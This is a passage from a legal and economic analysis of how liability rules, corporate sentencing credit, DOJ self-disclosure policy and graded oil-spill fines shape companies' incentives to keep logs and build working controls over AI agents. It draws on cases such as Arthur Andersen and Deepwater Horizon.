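Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper on the subject of their 1986 article, explain why. Let *x* be the amount of risk that a company leaves in place, *H*(*x*) the expected harm, and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds the risk excessive and makes the company pay for all the harm. The company expects to pay *F*(*x*) × *H*(*x*). Because *F* is less than 1, it bears only part of the harm and has a reason to take too little care. But extra care also reduces *F*, and with it the chance of paying anything at all. Starting from the socially best level of risk,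 the company will take too much care if

*F*′(*x*) × *H*(*x*) > [1 − *F*(*x*)] × *H*′(*x*)

where *F*′ and *H*′ are the amounts by which *F* and *H* rise with a small increase in risk.

Suppose a deployer's agents cause expected harm of 10 a year, and there is a 30% chance that a court would find its controls inadequate, so it expects to pay 3. An impressive certification scheme costs 2 a year and reduces expected harm only to 9, so it costs society more than it saves. But it also reduces the chance of liability to 10%, which cuts the deployer's expected payment to 0.9. This saves the deployer 2.1, so it buys the certificate. A better alarm system, also costing 2, would reduce expected harm to 7. But if judges barely noticed it and the chance of liability fell only to 25%, the deployer would save just 1.25 and wouldn't buy it.

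Uncertainty can therefore distort the kind of control that companies choose as well as the amount, favouring a thick manual over a working alarm.

Lawmakers could make a company found liable pay only for the harm beyond what adequate controls would have allowed. Calfee and Craswell show that this would remove the incentive to take too much care. The incentive to take too little would remain, but multiplying those damages by 1/*F* would correct it. If the company must pay for all the harm, that multiplier is always too high, and the right one is sometimes less than one.

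Another option is a constant fine, the same for everyone found liable. The right fine is *H*′/*F*′, the additional harm from slightly more risk divided by the additional chance of punishment. If slightly weaker controls would add 1 to the expected harm and two percentage points to the chance of liability, the right fine is 50. A constant fine can produce the right amount of care as long as better controls make a finding of liability less likely, which they would not do if the penalty ignored precautions entirely.

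The model assumes that companies are alike and risk-neutral, and its ambiguous result gives lawmakers little guidance. *Probabilistic Compliance* uses a different framework, in which clearer law tends to make companies take more compliant positions, while the market for legal advice tends to erode compliance over time. A regulator can counter that erosion by clarifying the law or by reminding companies that it is still ambiguous.

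Companies themselves may want clarity. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that greater uncertainty about the law or the facts harms companies when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations. Logs can reduce uncertainty about the facts, although a company may prefer that uncertainty if the facts would count against it.

### When logs help the plaintiff

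The example with *q* = 1 favors keeping logs, because it assumes that someone would trace every incident even without them. The next table adds a case in which logs raise the chance of tracing from 30% to 90%, as monitoring did in the earlier example, while *r* still rises from 50% to 90%.

| Penalty | Chance of tracing | Expected penalty without logs | Expected penalty with logs | Value of logs |
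|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 500 | 100% in both cases | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| 300 for everyone | 100% in both cases | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 or 500 | 30% without logs, 90% with them | 9 | 12.6 | −3.6 |
| 300 for everyone | 30% without logs, 90% with them | 9 | 27 | −18 |

Grading the penalty by intent makes the logs much less costly to the company, but they still save it money only if outsiders could trace more than 42% of incidents without them. Below that level, the law would need to reward the logging itself to make the company want the logs, as a composite regime does.

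Logs can also reduce *r*. If they contain an engineer's warning that a manager ignored, a court may treat a merely disorganised deployer as one that knew the risk and didn't care. If *r* fell from 50% to 20%, the expected penalty in the original example would rise from 30 to 42.

Ramakrishnan (2026) makes this objection about testing and disclosure in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that investigates its model's risks can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But records of that investigation may also help plaintiffs prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan adds that a plaintiff with strong evidence of negligence often gets some leeway in proving causation, so damaging records can raise *q* while lowering *r*.

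In other industries, regulators push companies to test and disclose despite this risk. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI because it has no comparable regulation. The argument rests on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, not on evidence that AI companies have stopped testing.

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how both sides can use a company's safety record. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and released the chatbot over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI has answered that the model passed thorough testing before release. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to look for this sort of evidence even where they don't need it to win, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages.

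For the same reason, strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Evidence of fault would still affect punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more damaging to the company, because it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can either publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run a copy, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can log what users do. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but it also makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to trace the attack to the model. The developer therefore has an incentive to choose the riskier release under either strict liability or negligence, although under negligence a court could also find that the release was unreasonable.

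A different remedy is to put developers at a disadvantage in court when they can't produce evidence of their care. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something that resembles a serious human wrong, a jury should be able to infer negligence from that alone, and that courts might go further and require the developer to prove it took care. The developer would then need records. Yao would include forensic logging in the developer's duty of care, and would not treat missing logs as neutral when the company controlled the logging.

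A presumption against companies without logs lowers their *r* in the formula. If a careless deployer without logs had only a 10% chance of an accurate verdict, it would expect to pay 46, and logs would be worth 32 instead of 16. The presumption would also catch malicious deployers, since they have the most to hide. It would be hard on a small company that lost its files by accident, and it would do nothing about harm that nobody traced to a company.

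### Whether the developer or the operator should pay

With AI, a court may also have to decide which company was careless. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides responsibility according to who made each design choice. Developers would answer for a model's basic capabilities and dispositions, and deployers for its safeguards, audience and use. If a deployer removed a chatbot's memory between messages, and the chatbot missed an obvious pattern of violent planning as a result, responsibility would shift from the developer towards the deployer. To establish this, a court would need records of who configured what.

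Economists ask which allocation of liability prevents more harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a developer who decides how much to invest in accuracy, which users can't observe. An operator, such as a doctor or an engineer, then decides whether to use the system, whether to pay to check its output, and whether to take an action that might harm others.

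If the operator is liable, it has the right incentives to check and to act. If the developer is liable, the operator has less reason to check and may use the system partly to shift the blame. But the developer has a reason to improve accuracy only if it is liable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operators should be liable only where getting them to check is essential. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks, developer liability works better.

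Some of their results are less intuitive. Better underlying technology can make things worse by leading operators to stop checking too soon. Operators who check better can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. And when the developer is liable, operators may use AI too little because they know they won't check it properly and fear for their reputations.

The operator in this model checks one recommendation before acting on it. An agent may take thousands of actions in a night, so its operator has to rely on permissions, automated monitoring and a way to stop it. The argument for operator liability probably holds for longer with agents, because even a very accurate agent can do damage if the operator gives it the wrong access.

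De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the operator breached a duty to supervise. This rule further narrows the case for ordinary operator liability, but it can require a lot of information that a court can verify. To escape liability, an operator would have to show that it had supervised the system, so it would have a reason to keep logs that it would not have under a uniform penalty.

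Moving liability between companies may have less effect when they can negotiate. Tsoy extends the model of safety investment to make the provider liable for accidents as well. Extra liability directly increases investment, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety, and either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and nobody's investment or profit changes.

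*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. When several parties can reduce it, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in doing so. At present, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. The book's claim that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately seems too strong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, though only in certain discrimination cases. Under a rule like that, each company benefits from records of what the other did wrong, but has the same reason as before to worry about what its own records show.

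## Credit for compliance programmes in corporate criminal law

An American company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job, intending at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, and the rule applies even if the company had forbidden the act. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a local association. His managers had twice told him not to take part in any such boycott, but a federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

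The company's precautions therefore don't affect whether it is guilty, but they matter when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and when a judge sets the fine.

The rule applies only if an employee has the state of mind the crime requires, so it matters to deployers mainly when an employee misuses an agent, or learns what it is doing and lets it continue.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. As regulators began to examine Enron's accounts that autumn, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents after others in the firm had reminded them of its policy on which papers to keep. Prosecutors charged the firm itself, and in June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice.

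The judge fined Andersen $500,000 and sentenced it to five years' probation, which a firm of its size could easily have borne. But a convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. Clients had been leaving since the indictment in March. Almost all of the firm's roughly 28,000 employees in the United States left.

In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, but the Court held that the crime required awareness of wrongdoing. The jury therefore never had to decide whether the shredding was a cover-up or a badly timed clear-out of files.

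Andersen is the standard example of the ruinous penalty in Hamdani and Klement's model, but it may be unusual. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Most companies depend less on a licence and a reputation than an accounting firm does.

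### How a judge calculates the fine

The federal rules for sentencing companies took effect in November 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the judicial agency that wrote them, had considered two approaches in 1986, according to its thirty-year review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). One emphasised the company's culpability and ability to pay, and the other emphasised the harm and the likelihood of detection, much as economists recommend. The final rules are based on the seriousness of the offence and the company's culpability, so a judge doesn't have to estimate how likely the company was to be caught.

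Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the judge first finds the base fine, which is the largest of a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain, and the loss it caused. Loss counts only if the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so harm from negligence doesn't raise the base fine in this way.

The judge then works out a culpability score, starting from 5. The score rises by up to 5 points if senior staff took part in the crime, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it, with more points for larger companies. Obstructing justice adds 3, and past misconduct and breach of a court order can each add 1 or 2. An effective compliance programme, the company's internal system for preventing and detecting crime, subtracts 3. Accepting responsibility subtracts 1, or 2 if the company also cooperates fully, or 5 if it does both and also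 reported the crime promptly, before an investigation was imminent.

The score determines two multipliers, which turn the base fine into a range. A score of 5 gives multipliers of 1 and 2. They rise to 2 and 4 at a score of 10 or more, and fall to 0.05 and 0.2 at zero or less. The ranges have been advisory since 2005, but the judge normally picks a fine within the range and adds any profit from the crime that the company won't return to victims.

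Suppose an employee at a deployer with 1,200 staff uses its agent to steal a rival's data, and the base fine is $10 million.

| The company's conduct | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, no cooperation | 5 | $10m–$20m |
| No programme, cooperated | 3 | $6m–$12m |
| Effective programme, no cooperation | 2 | $4m–$8m |
| Effective programme, cooperated | 0 | $0.5m–$2m |
| No programme, reported the crime and cooperated | 0 | $0.5m–$2m |
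| Effective programme, reported the crime and cooperated | −3 | $0.5m–$2m |
| Senior managers took part, then obstructed the investigation | 12 | $20m–$40m |

(In the rows with cooperation, the company also accepts responsibility.)

For a company that cooperates, the programme cuts the minimum fine from $6 million to $500,000. Such a company gets no further reduction for reporting its own crime, because the multipliers stop falling once the culpability score reaches zero. But a company that learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it loses the credit for its programme.

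The credit is also generally unavailable when senior managers were involved, which rules it out in some of the largest cases. Law Insider's *Culpability Score*, a collection of clauses from real agreements, includes a clause with a base fine of $208 million and a culpability score of 7, which gives a fine range of $291.2 million to $582.4 million. A score three points lower would have reduced the range to between $166.4 million and $332.8 million, but 4 of the company's points were for the involvement of senior staff.

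The fines resemble Arlen and Kraakman's composite regime. Whether the discount is enough to justify a compliance programme depends on how sure the company is of getting it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that monitoring cuts the yearly chance of an offence from 20% to 12% but raises the chance of detection from 30% to 90%. At the minimum fines for a cooperating company, the deployer expects to pay $360,000 a year without the programme. With the programme, it expects to pay $54,000 if judges always grant the credit and $648,000 if they never do. Even before counting the cost of the programme, the deployer saves money only if its chance of getting the credit is roughly even or better.

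### Eleven companies in thirty years

Courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 of them received the credit for an effective programme. Grilli and colleagues found that none of the 11 had reported its own offence. Six had fewer than 50 employees, and seven had points added because staff with authority had taken part in the crime or tolerated it.

This is partly because the question often never arose. Judges applied the fine rules to only 49% of the organisations, because the rules leave out environmental offences, most food and drug offences, and import and export offences, and because many defendants could not pay. Of the organisations with data on compliance programmes, 89.6% had none. Most were small, with 70.4% employing fewer than 50 people and only 6.4% employing 1,000 or more.

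The low count could be a sign of success. Since 1999, federal prosecutors have had instructions to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. If they usually decline to charge companies with good programmes, few companies that deserve the credit would reach a sentencing judge. The same reasoning would explain why only 1.5% of organisations sentenced under the fine rules got the 5-point reduction for reporting themselves. The Commission's data also leave out companies that settled without a conviction.

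But that explanation does not cover the 398 organisations that had some kind of programme and were still sentenced. Fewer than 3% of them received the credit, although the fine rules will not have applied to some of them. The share of sentenced organisations that reported having a programme was mostly below 20% for decades, but it was 58% in fiscal 2021. Programmes had spread to the kinds of companies that commit federal crimes, and judges treated few of them as effective.

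Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to prosecutions. The figures can't establish this without a comparison group, because a 20-person firm that has never broken the law probably has no formal compliance programme either. To learn whether programmes prevent crime or prosecution, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without them, including companies that prosecutors did not prosecute.

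The figures show that a company would be unwise to build a compliance programme just for 3 points at sentencing. Any serious financial reward has to come from prosecutors, before sentencing.

### Credit before any charge

Prosecutors can reward a company by declining to charge it (a declination). They can also sign a non-prosecution agreement, under which the company pays and reforms and prosecutors file no charges, or a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file charges but suspend them. All three let the company avoid a conviction like the one that put Arthur Andersen out of business.

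In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first corporate enforcement policy covering all criminal cases except antitrust, replacing separate policies. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reported the crime, cooperated fully and fixed what went wrong, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains from the crime and compensate victims.

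A company that narrowly misses these conditions normally gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the 2025 policy for the Department's Criminal Division had promised a 75% reduction. In the example above, a deployer that cooperated but had no compliance programme would face a minimum fine of $6 million, which the discount would reduce to $1.5 million to $3 million.

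The Department of Justice defines a voluntary report narrowly. Under its 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, which the new policy closely follows, a report counts as voluntary only if the Department didn't already know of the misconduct, discovery wasn't imminent, and the company acted reasonably promptly and had no existing duty to tell the Department. An AI deployer might therefore get no credit for reporting an incident if its regulator or a contract already required it to tell the Department.

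The first "near-miss" agreement, in October 2026, shows how strictly prosecutors treat timing. Employees at the Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, had hidden from the company's trade compliance staff that some of its goods were going to a weapons manufacturer. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) recounts that a whistleblower raised part of the problem in April 2022 and the company investigated. The company was still investigating a second set of allegations in October 2022 when a journalist called, and it went to prosecutors days before the article appeared.

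Prosecutors gave the company credit for its earlier efforts but refused a declination. It paid a criminal fine of about $488,000, forfeited the same amount, and accepted three years of obligations. It would have had to give up its gains even under a declination, so the fine and the obligations were roughly the extra penalty for reporting late. By contrast, the German technology company Bosch reported before finishing its own investigation and received the policy's first declination in June. It agreed to pay $36 million over exports to the Chinese company Huawei, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

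Even with a declination, reporting a crime can cost a company more than staying silent. *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, from the law firm Steptoe, argues that the policy largely fails to account for the cost of disclosure and the chance that the government would never have found out. Suppose a crime earned a company $4 million and a full investigation would cost $3 million. If the company reports the crime and gets a declination, it gives up the $4 million and pays for the investigation, for a total of $7 million. If it says nothing and the authorities find out, it pays the same $7 million plus a fine of, say, $10 million. Silence therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 41%. If cooperating after discovery would halve the fine, that threshold rises to 58%, so leniency for companies that cooperate late weakens the incentive to report early.

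The threat of a collapse like Andersen's has the opposite effect. If a conviction would also cost the company $100 million in lost business, and cooperating late would not prevent the conviction, reporting costs less than staying silent once the chance of discovery passes about 6%. Much of the policy's effect probably comes from letting companies avoid a conviction rather than from the discount on the fine.

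The Department is also trying to make crimes more likely to be discovered. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* describes an October 2026 order that requires the leaders of the Department's fraud prosecutors to design rewards for whistleblowers, including some who took part in the crime. The order also directs prosecutors to give "great weight" to whether managers knew of the crime and whether anyone concealed it, so the charging decision depends on fault as well as precautions.

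### What prosecutors ask about AI

Prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to help judge a compliance programme. They ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The 2024 edition added questions about AI. National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program That Satisfies Both DOJ and SEC Compliance* lists them.

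Several of the questions concern control infrastructure. Prosecutors ask whether controls confine the technology to its intended purposes, how the company monitors and enforces accountability for its use, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI. They also ask how the company limits "deliberate or reckless misuse", including by insiders, and how it curbs unintended consequences. The question about misuse fits the usual scope of criminal law, but the one about unintended consequences goes further, because an AI agent can cause them at a company where nobody meant any harm.

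In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the government's term for advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that officials highlighted controls on agents, real-time monitoring of their impact, and independent testing. These resemble engineering safeguards more than the 2024 questions did.

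The 2025 disclosure policy gives companies a further reason to keep records. To get credit for putting things right, a company must analyse the root cause, retain its business records properly and control its staff's use of disappearing messages. A deployer that had never logged its agent's actions would struggle to explain why the agent acted as it did.

None of the questions is worth a fixed number of points, so a company can't work out how much a better sandbox would save it. Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that companies facing this kind of uncertainty will favour the controls that most impress an assessor.

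### Cosmetic compliance

Critics of compliance credit think that many programmes are just for show, like Enron's 64-page code of ethics. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and that they might largely serve to make a company look legitimate and reduce its liability. If so, the law deters too little crime while companies spend heavily on programmes that do nothing to prevent it.

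Companies responded to the 1991 rules. Grilli and colleagues note that observers credit the rules with helping to create a new occupation, the ethics and compliance officer. It is less clear what the companies spent their money on. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran surveyed large American companies in the mid-1990s and reported in 1999 that the great majority had adopted the cheap and possibly symbolic parts of an ethics programme, such as written codes. The companies differed widely in how much they did to put those codes into practice.

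McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) tested the assumption behind the credit more directly by comparing large companies' ethics programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. They found no sign that the programmes reduced violations. This weakens the case for the credit, but it isn't decisive. Companies may adopt programmes because they have bad safety records, and a programme that encourages workers to complain could increase the number of violations that inspectors find. Safety violations also differ from the frauds that most compliance programmes aim to stop.

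It is hard to say how much of the spending was due to leniency, because the sentencing rules applied to every company at once and left no unaffected companies for comparison. Other pressures also followed closely, including a 1996 Delaware decision on directors' duty to oversee compliance and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse.

In response to the criticism, the US Sentencing Commission tightened its definition of an effective programme in 2004, requiring training for senior staff and a culture that encourages lawful conduct. The Department of Justice has also hired prosecutors with compliance experience. Prosecutors still have to judge a programme after it has failed at least once, and they rely largely on what the company shows them.

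AI controls may be easier to judge than ethics training. An outside tester can try to get an agent out of its sandbox, or set off an alarm at 3 a.m. and time the response. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a code of conduct. If prosecutors give credit for the results of such tests, companies will have a reason to buy controls that work. The experience of the 1990s suggests that many companies will supply only a policy document if prosecutors accept one.

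### The effect on the three deployers

A careful deployer whose controls fail has usually committed no crime, because no employee intended the harm. If an employee deliberately used the agent to harm a stranger despite the controls, the company would be guilty under the *Hilton* rule, but it could expect prosecutors not to charge it if it found the crime and reported it quickly. Its logs would help it do both. If prosecutors charged it anyway and it cooperated, its fine in the example could be as low as $500,000, provided the judge accepted its programme as effective.

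The careless deployer often escapes criminal law too, because negligence alone isn't enough for most serious offences. But if an employee does commit a crime, a deployer that saved money by not having a compliance programme faces a fine of at least $6 million, even if it cooperates. It is also less likely to discover the crime in time to report it. If its senior managers chose not to look, a judge can treat that as wilful ignorance and raise the fine further.

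The malicious deployer faces the heaviest penalties. Its managers may go to prison, and their involvement normally rules out credit for the company's programme and weighs against a declination. In the example, the company's fine would be $20 million to $40 million if its managers also obstructed the investigation. If the company existed mainly to commit crimes, the judge would set the fine high enough to take all its net assets, up to the statutory maximum. The rules have required this for 4% of the organisations sentenced since 1992.

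## Fines that rise with fault and credit for self-reporting in pollution law

In criminal law, most of the reward for good controls depends on a prosecutor's judgement. American pollution law sets more of the terms in advance. The Clean Water Act caps the fine for each barrel of oil a company spills, and the cap almost quadruples if the company was grossly negligent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has a standing policy of waiving much of the fine for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

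### A fine for each barrel

The owner or operator of a vessel or well that spills a harmful quantity of oil generally owes a civil fine under the Act, however careful it was. In 1990 Congress set the maximum at $1,000 per barrel, or $3,000 if the spill resulted from "gross negligence or willful misconduct". Inflation adjustments had raised these maximums to $1,100 and $4,300 by 2010. After its spill that year, BP argued that the increase from $3,000 to $4,300 was invalid. Without that increase, its maximum fine would have been about $4.1 billion lower. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) rejected the argument in an order on the maximum penalty.

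The judge sets the fine, up to the maximum, by weighing eight factors, including the seriousness of the spill, the company's culpability, its past violations, its efforts to limit the damage and the money it saved by breaking the law.

Before 1990, the maximum US fine for an oil spill was $50,000, however much oil escaped. It rose to $250,000 only if the government proved wilful wrongdoing that the company's managers knew of or shared in. Congress rewrote the law after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil off Alaska in 1989. The committee that settled the final text wrote that fines should give companies an additional incentive to reduce human error.

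The same legislation, the Oil Pollution Act, makes the responsible company pay for the whole clean-up but caps its liability for other damage. In 2010 the cap for an offshore well was $75 million. A company loses the cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, even if the fault was an employee's or a contractor's.

Both laws distinguish ordinary carelessness from gross negligence, but neither separates gross negligence from malice. A company that was extremely careless faces the same maximum fine as one that meant to pollute, and both companies lose the cap.

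### What failed on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

The crew had been sealing the well with cement so that they could leave it. Before removing the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil, they ran a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for signs that something is pushing in from below. The readings were contradictory, which counts as a failure. Don Vidrine, BP's senior man on the rig, accepted the test as a success, though he later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely".

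About an hour later, Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, told Vidrine in effect that the test could not have succeeded with those readings. They finished talking about 36 minutes before the oil and gas passed the last point where the crew could easily have contained them. Neither man ordered a new test, and Vidrine approved the removal of more mud. Hafle could have checked the well's data on his own computer.

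In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase One Trial* (2014), the court held that this episode alone amounted to gross negligence and wilful misconduct by BP. It reached the same result separately by adding up a series of lesser failures. BP had drilled the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin and had not checked whether a valve meant to keep cement in place had closed. It skipped a cement bond log, a survey that shows whether the cement has set properly, and let other work go on while the mud was being removed, which distracted the people watching the well. It also used leftover material, meant for plugging leaks in the rock, as a spacer between the mud and the seawater that replaced it. This material caused a false reading during the pressure test. The court said profit drove the decisions to drill the last 100 feet, skip the cement bond log and use the leftover material.

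Transocean's main failures were in monitoring and emergency shutdown. Its crew misread the test too, and then missed signs that the well was flowing. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, should have closed automatically after the explosion, but Transocean had not maintained it properly. The court found that the preventer would have sealed the well if it had worked.

The cement and the blowout preventer were preventive controls, and the pressure test checked whether one of them had worked. The test gave a correct warning, which BP's staff overrode. The court stressed that running the test again would have cost little compared with the harm that might follow.

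### Whether ignorance lowers the fine

BP argued that gross negligence requires a company to know of the risk and ignore it. The government argued that an extreme departure from reasonable care is enough, whatever the company knew. The court preferred the government's definition, but it also found that Vidrine and Hafle had been reckless, so BP would have lost under either definition.

The choice of definition affects the incentive to monitor. Under BP's version, a company could lower its expected fine by arranging to know less. If Houston had received no live data and Hafle had never spoken to the rig, BP would have had a better argument that nobody recognised the danger. Under the government's version, a company can't rely on the absence of such evidence, because running a dangerous well with nobody watching may itself be an extreme departure from reasonable care. Records can still hurt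 a company, however, and Hafle's remark was among the most damaging evidence against BP.

A company's planned controls can also keep it in the lower grade. According to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, wastewater tanks at a CITGO refinery overflowed during a rainstorm. The trial judge found only ordinary negligence, noting that CITGO had a plan for its overloaded tanks and was already building a third one, and that about 11 inches of rain fell that day. CITGO's investment helped it avoid the higher maximum fine even though the tanks overflowed.

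In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015), the court applied similar reasoning to BP's preparations for stopping a blowout. It refused to find gross negligence, largely because BP's plan complied with federal rules and industry practice. The court accepted that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, as in the tugboat case, but said that compliance still tends to weigh against a finding of culpability. A company that only wants to stay in the lower grade of fault therefore has a reason to match its rivals' controls but little reason to exceed them.

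Under the Clean Water Act, BP was liable for the gross negligence of any employee, whatever their rank. For punitive damages, however, Fifth Circuit precedent required the reckless conduct to come from company policy or a policymaking official. Vidrine and Hafle had no power to make policy, so the court awarded no punitive damages, although it thought that BP's conduct deserved them and that two other federal circuits would have allowed them. The precedent gives senior managers a reason to avoid involvement in safety decisions.

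Transocean tried to use an older law that limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the vessel after the accident. Its vessel had sunk in the Gulf, so the limit would have been low. The court refused to apply it because the protection is lost if managers knew, or should have known, of the fault behind the accident, and the court held Transocean's managers responsible for the poorly maintained blowout preventer.

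### From 3.19 million barrels to $5.5 billion

No meter had measured the flow, so the two sides estimated it from the pressure and the rock. The government claimed 4.19 million barrels and BP 2.45 million, not counting the oil that ships had collected before it reached the sea. The court found that the amount was 3.19 million. The maximum fine would have been about $3.5 billion at $1,100 a barrel, but was about $13.7 billion at $4,300.

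BP settled for a fine of $5.5 billion after the trial over the amount but before the judge had ruled on its share. The Justice Department's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* says that 80% of the fine would go towards restoring the Gulf region. The fine was 40% of the maximum for gross negligence, but $2 billion more than BP could have owed without that finding. The full settlement was $20.8 billion, including $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, according to Process Instrumentation's *US, Gulf states reach $20B settlement with BP*. BP had separately agreed to a $4 billion criminal plea in 2012, according to EPA's *Deepwater Horizon*.

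| Company | Role | Court's view of its conduct | Share of fault | Civil fine under the Act | Fine per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, owned 65% of the well | Reckless | 67% | $5.5 billion | $1,724 |
| Transocean | Owned and ran the rig | Negligent | 30% | $1 billion | $313 |
| Halliburton | Supplied cement and well monitoring | Negligent | 3% | None sought | – |
| Anadarko | Owned 25%, no part in operations | Not negligent | None | $159.5 million | $50 |
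| MOEX | Owned 10%, no part in operations | Settled before trial | None | $70 million | $22 |

(All the fines except Anadarko's came from settlements.)

Halliburton's 3% share of the fault reflects only a lapse in watching the well. The court called its conduct over the cement egregious, including unofficial tests after the accident and the destruction of computer simulations, but found that the unstable cement had not caused the blowout. Shares of fault measure what contributed to the spill, so any punishment for destroying records afterwards has to come by other means.

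Anadarko was fined for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill under strict liability, even though it did nothing wrong. It had no authority over the drilling, and its access to information about the well gave it no duty to step in. The government still asked for more than $1 billion. In his ruling on the fine, *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"*, Judge Carl Barbier weighed the seriousness of the spill against Anadarko's lack of fault. He chose $50 a barrel, 4.5% of the maximum fine it faced, according to OE Digital's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*. Montgomery McCracken's *Deepwater Horizon*, a law firm's summary, notes that the judge saw the fine's primary aim as punishment and deterrence, which is hard to apply to a company that wasn't at fault.

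The fines BP and Anadarko paid rose more steeply with fault than the statute's two maximums do. The higher maximum is about four times the lower one, but BP's fine was 34 times Anadarko's, and still 13 times as large after allowing for their different shares of the well. Most of that gap came from bargaining and judicial discretion, which a company can't easily predict when deciding what to spend on controls.

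Charging by the barrel also gives a company a reason to limit a spill after it has begun, which a flat penalty for each incident does not. The ships collected 810,000 barrels at the wellhead that would otherwise have added as much as $3.5 billion to BP's maximum fine. The drawback is that the company gains from a low estimate of the spill. The court found that BP had misrepresented the flow rate during the spill, though nobody had shown that this delayed the capping of the well.

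### Whether the higher fine improved the controls

BP had a financial reason to take more care. Barbier estimated that the well's owners had avoided $13.5 million in costs: $10 million from using the leftover material, $1.5 million from skipping the cement log and $2 million from not repairing the cement. Spending that $13.5 million would be justified for a company if it cut the chance of such a spill by about one in 260 under the lower maximum fine, or about one in 1,000 under the higher one.

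The responsible companies also had to pay for the spill response, which cost about $14 billion, regardless of fault. With that included, gross negligence raised the total at stake from $17.5 billion to $27.7 billion, an increase of about 58%, although it raised the fine alone fourfold. A company that ignored the risk of paying the smaller total would probably have ignored the larger one too. The people whose decisions caused the spill were short of time and money on a difficult well, and may never have thought about the fine.

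The blowout came two decades after Congress introduced the higher grade of fine, but one disaster isn't enough to judge how many others the law prevented. Spills from tankers in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the Oil Pollution Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and raised fines for careful and careless companies alike, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of grading fines by fault.

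### Credit for finding your own violations

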